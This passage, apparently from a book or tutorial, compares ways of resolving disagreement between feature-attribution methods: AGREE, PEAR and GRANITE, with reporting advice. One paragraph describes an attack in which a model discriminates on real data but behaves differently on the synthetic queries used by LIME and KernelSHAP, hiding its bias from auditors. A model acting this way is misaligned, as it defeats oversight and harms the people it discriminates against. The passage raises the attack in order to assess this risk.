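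A large model has too many combinations of features to test them all, but it is enough to start with the features in dispute. Testing two disputed features that support the output takes four runs: one with both features, two with only one of them, and one with neither. If removing both lowers the output by more than the two separate removals added together, the features can at least partly replace each other. If it lowers the output by less, they work together. In the study-room model, removing the desk, the lamp, or both lowers the output by 2 in each case, because the joint effect requires both.

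If a third feature could replace the other two, all four runs might give the same output, and the analyst would have to remove a larger group of features. For photographs, the test is also worth repeating with a second way of filling in the removed regions. If the answer changes, the conflict was about how to represent a missing feature, and a third attribution method won't settle it.

### Averaging the explanations

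Some participants in the study wanted to combine the two charts. *AGREE* (Pirie, Wiratunga and colleagues, 2023) presents a systematic way to do this, which converts each explainer's scores into ranks and averages the ranks, giving more weight to explainers that agree with the others. To judge whether two explainers agree about a case, the method finds the cases whose explanations are most similar to that case's under one explainer, then checks whether they are also similar under the other.

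Pirie and colleagues tested AGREE, which combines the feature ranks from different explanations, on neural networks trained on eight public datasets. They used the combined ranks as feature weights for a nearest-neighbour predictor, which predicts each case from the five most similar ones, and measured its accuracy or error. For explanations of single predictions, AGREE matched or beat a plain average of the ranks on seven of the eight datasets. For overall feature importance, it brought no significant improvement.

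This test doesn't show that the combined explanations are faithful. The nearest-neighbour predictor is a different model, and it benefits from features that help predict the outcome, whether or not the neural network used them. For example, weights that emphasised the animal might improve the predictor but misdescribe the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow.

Averages also depend on which methods take part. On the small network, let tied features share a rank, and average the ranks from occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values:

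| Methods averaged | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | *x*₃ | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, Integrated Gradients, Shapley values | 1.67 | 2.33 | 2.00 | *x*₁ |
| The same, plus the gradient and gradient times input | 2.00 | 2.40 | 1.60 | *x*₃ |

The two added methods give the same scores as occlusion, so they contribute no new information about the ranking, but including them changes which feature comes first. Weighting by agreement would favour this majority even more. Neither average shows that *x*₁ and *x*₂ can replace each other.

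Elangovan and Ting object that aggregation methods assume consensus is always desirable and achievable. Consensus isn't desirable in the example of the two investments. Averaging the two opposite rankings gives a tie, which is the wrong answer both for someone deciding where to put the next dollar and for someone asking where most of the capital came from.

Averaging explanations can reduce random error when they all estimate the same quantity, as repeated runs of KernelSHAP with the same masking do. If they measure different quantities, averaging makes them more alike by discarding information about what each one measured.

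### Training the model so that explanations agree

Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, change the model instead. Their method, PEAR, adds a penalty for disagreement between explanations to the quantity that training minimises:

(1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × disagreement.

The disagreement term compares the plain gradient with Integrated Gradients by correlating both their scores and their ranks. The developer chooses λ, which sets how much agreement counts relative to accuracy.

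They trained small networks on three tables with six or seven features each. On the California Housing data, with λ = 0.5, pairwise rank agreement between the gradient and Integrated Gradients rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, neither of which was used in training, rose from 56%, barely above chance, to 79%. Accuracy on the Electricity data fell by less than two percentage points, and on all three tables the networks remained more accurate than a linear model.

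Schwarzschild and colleagues tested whether agreement had risen because the explanations had become meaningless by adding random features with no predictive value to the data. On the Electricity data, LIME placed at least one of these features in its top five for 11.8% of predictions after ordinary training and 9.1% after PEAR. For SmoothGrad on the Bank Marketing data, the figure fell from 43.1% to less than 1%. So the explanations still separated useful features from noise, sometimes better than before. The test doesn't show whether they ranked the useful features correctly.

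PEAR can't resolve a conflict about a model already in use, because retraining produces a different model. But it may produce a model for which the choice of method matters less. If that model is simpler, users can learn something true about it from the agreement. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that PEAR made the networks more nearly linear, but linearity alone doesn't explain the greater agreement. When they made other networks more linear by penalising large weights, agreement hardly improved. Similarly, the investment formula is linear but still produces opposite rankings. PEAR must therefore have changed something else as well. The networks may have come to rely on a few features with much steeper slopes than the rest, so that multiplying by the features' values rarely changed the order.

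Training on explanations also risks improving how they look without improving the model's behaviour on real cases. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack that does this. The model discriminates on real data, but LIME and KernelSHAP don't reveal this because they query it with unrealistic inputs, on which it behaves differently. PEAR isn't designed to deceive, and its results don't suggest that it does. Still, Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge that consensus doesn't inherently make a model more interpretable, and they leave open whether people would make better judgements with models trained for consensus.

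### Splitting the data into regions

GRANITE, a method by Herbinger and colleagues, leaves the model unchanged and explains it separately in different regions of the data. It searches for regions where features interact little and are nearly independent, since the explanations should agree there. To find these regions, it builds a decision tree. At each step, it tries splitting the data at various values of each feature, recomputes the explanations within the two parts, and keeps the split that leaves the least disagreement.

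One split is enough for the small network. Dividing the inputs by whether *x*₁ is on gives

- *x*₁ on: *f* = 1 + 0.4*x*₃
- *x*₁ off: *f* = *x*₂ + 0.4*x*₃.

Neither formula contains an interaction, so methods that handle interactions differently now agree. Together the formulas describe the network exactly, which no list of three scores could do. The score for *x*₁ is 0 in both regions because its value is fixed within each one. A reader who saw the scores without the rule that defines the regions would wrongly conclude that the network ignores *x*₁. If the features can only be on or off, splitting on *x*₂ would work equally well, but a program that returns one tree won't show the other.

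Herbinger and colleagues applied GRANITE to models that predict hourly bicycle rentals from ten time and weather features. One tree split the data by working day and then by hour. Rentals peak at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days, so averaging over all days had hidden two different patterns. The next table shows how much of the original disagreement remained in new data as the tree grew, as a range across three types of model. Three levels of splits produce at most eight regions.

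| Source and type of explanation | One level | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactions, single predictions | 26–30% | 10–12% | 3–4% |
| Interactions, overall importance | 36–42% | 12–16% | 3–6% |
| Masking, single predictions | 36–37% | 15–18% | 11–16% |
| Masking, overall importance | 21–26% | 6–10% | 2–5% |

These are large reductions, but the method is built to minimise disagreement, which can fall without the explanations improving. In a region with a single case, masking would replace every feature with its own value, so every method would give every feature a score of 0. The methods would then agree perfectly without explaining anything. Herbinger and colleagues guard against this by requiring at least 20 cases per region and undoing splits that achieve little.

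Of the three remedies, GRANITE seems most likely to make explanations more faithful, because a good split identifies a condition under which the model behaves more simply. But it also changes the question being answered, because each explanation compares a case only with others in its region. A customer service manager who wants to know why Monday morning was busier than Sunday morning would need a comparison across regions.

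The method works best when the model's behaviour changes abruptly. Smooth changes can require many regions, which are hard to take in. The method's memory use grows with the square of the number of cases, and Herbinger and colleagues have so far applied it only to tabular data. It doesn't address conflicts between slopes and contributions.

### One method or several?

Elangovan and Ting argue that researchers shouldn't make a general claim about a model's explanations based on one method. Researchers should either use at least two methods with different mathematical foundations or limit the claim to the method they used. Elangovan and Ting compare an unqualified claim of stability to a claim of statistical significance that doesn't name the test. In their chest X-ray experiment, for example, a developer could report the LayerCAM result for InceptionV3 and leave out the less flattering one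 from Grad-CAM++. They also want makers of medical devices to name the attribution method when applying for approval, and to validate the device again if they change the method.

They argue that one well-chosen method isn't enough, because there are no agreed criteria for matching methods to models, and stability under one method doesn't make a model's explanations trustworthy in general.

Relying on a single method is easier to justify when the claim is narrow. If a bank wants to know whether removing a missed payment from an applicant's record would change the decision, it can make that change and run the model. Integrated Gradients measures something different, so a conflicting result from it wouldn't cast doubt on the bank's test. Elangovan and Ting's rule allows for this, because the claim is already limited to one specified test.

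A second method helps support a broad claim only if it could expose a failure of the first. The gradient and SmoothGrad would nearly always agree on tabular data. LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ are also closely related, so they could miss the same things. On the watermarked photographs, five methods agreed but didn't reveal which networks relied on the watermark. To show robustness, a study should explain why its methods would probably fail in different ways.

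Elangovan and Ting go further and propose that benchmarks penalise models whose explanations vary between methods. This could lower a model's score just because the methods measure different things. The investment formula, for example, would score badly in a benchmark that compared slopes with contributions, although anyone can read exactly what it does.

Whichever approach a study takes, others need to be able to reproduce it. Sarpong and Commey's checklist has ten items:

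| What to specify | Items |
|---|---|
| The question | The model and output score; the features and how the scores are displayed; the baseline |
| The method | The masking; the path or sampling scheme; properties such as completeness; the number of samples and the error |
| The evidence | A randomisation test; a measure of faithfulness and one of stability; known weaknesses in this setting |

Their credit model example ends with a warning that income and debt-to-income ratio are correlated, which makes the separate scores for each harder to interpret. For biomedical work, they also recommend reporting several methods in parallel and analysing why the methods differ.

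None of the ten items covers what the reader wants to find out. An author could complete the list for a set of SHAP scores and then use them to advise a loan applicant on what to change, even though the scores can't support that advice. An eleventh item could require authors to state the question in plain words and report the result of testing it on the model. Authors should write down the question before they see any explanations, so that they can't choose one to suit the map they like best.
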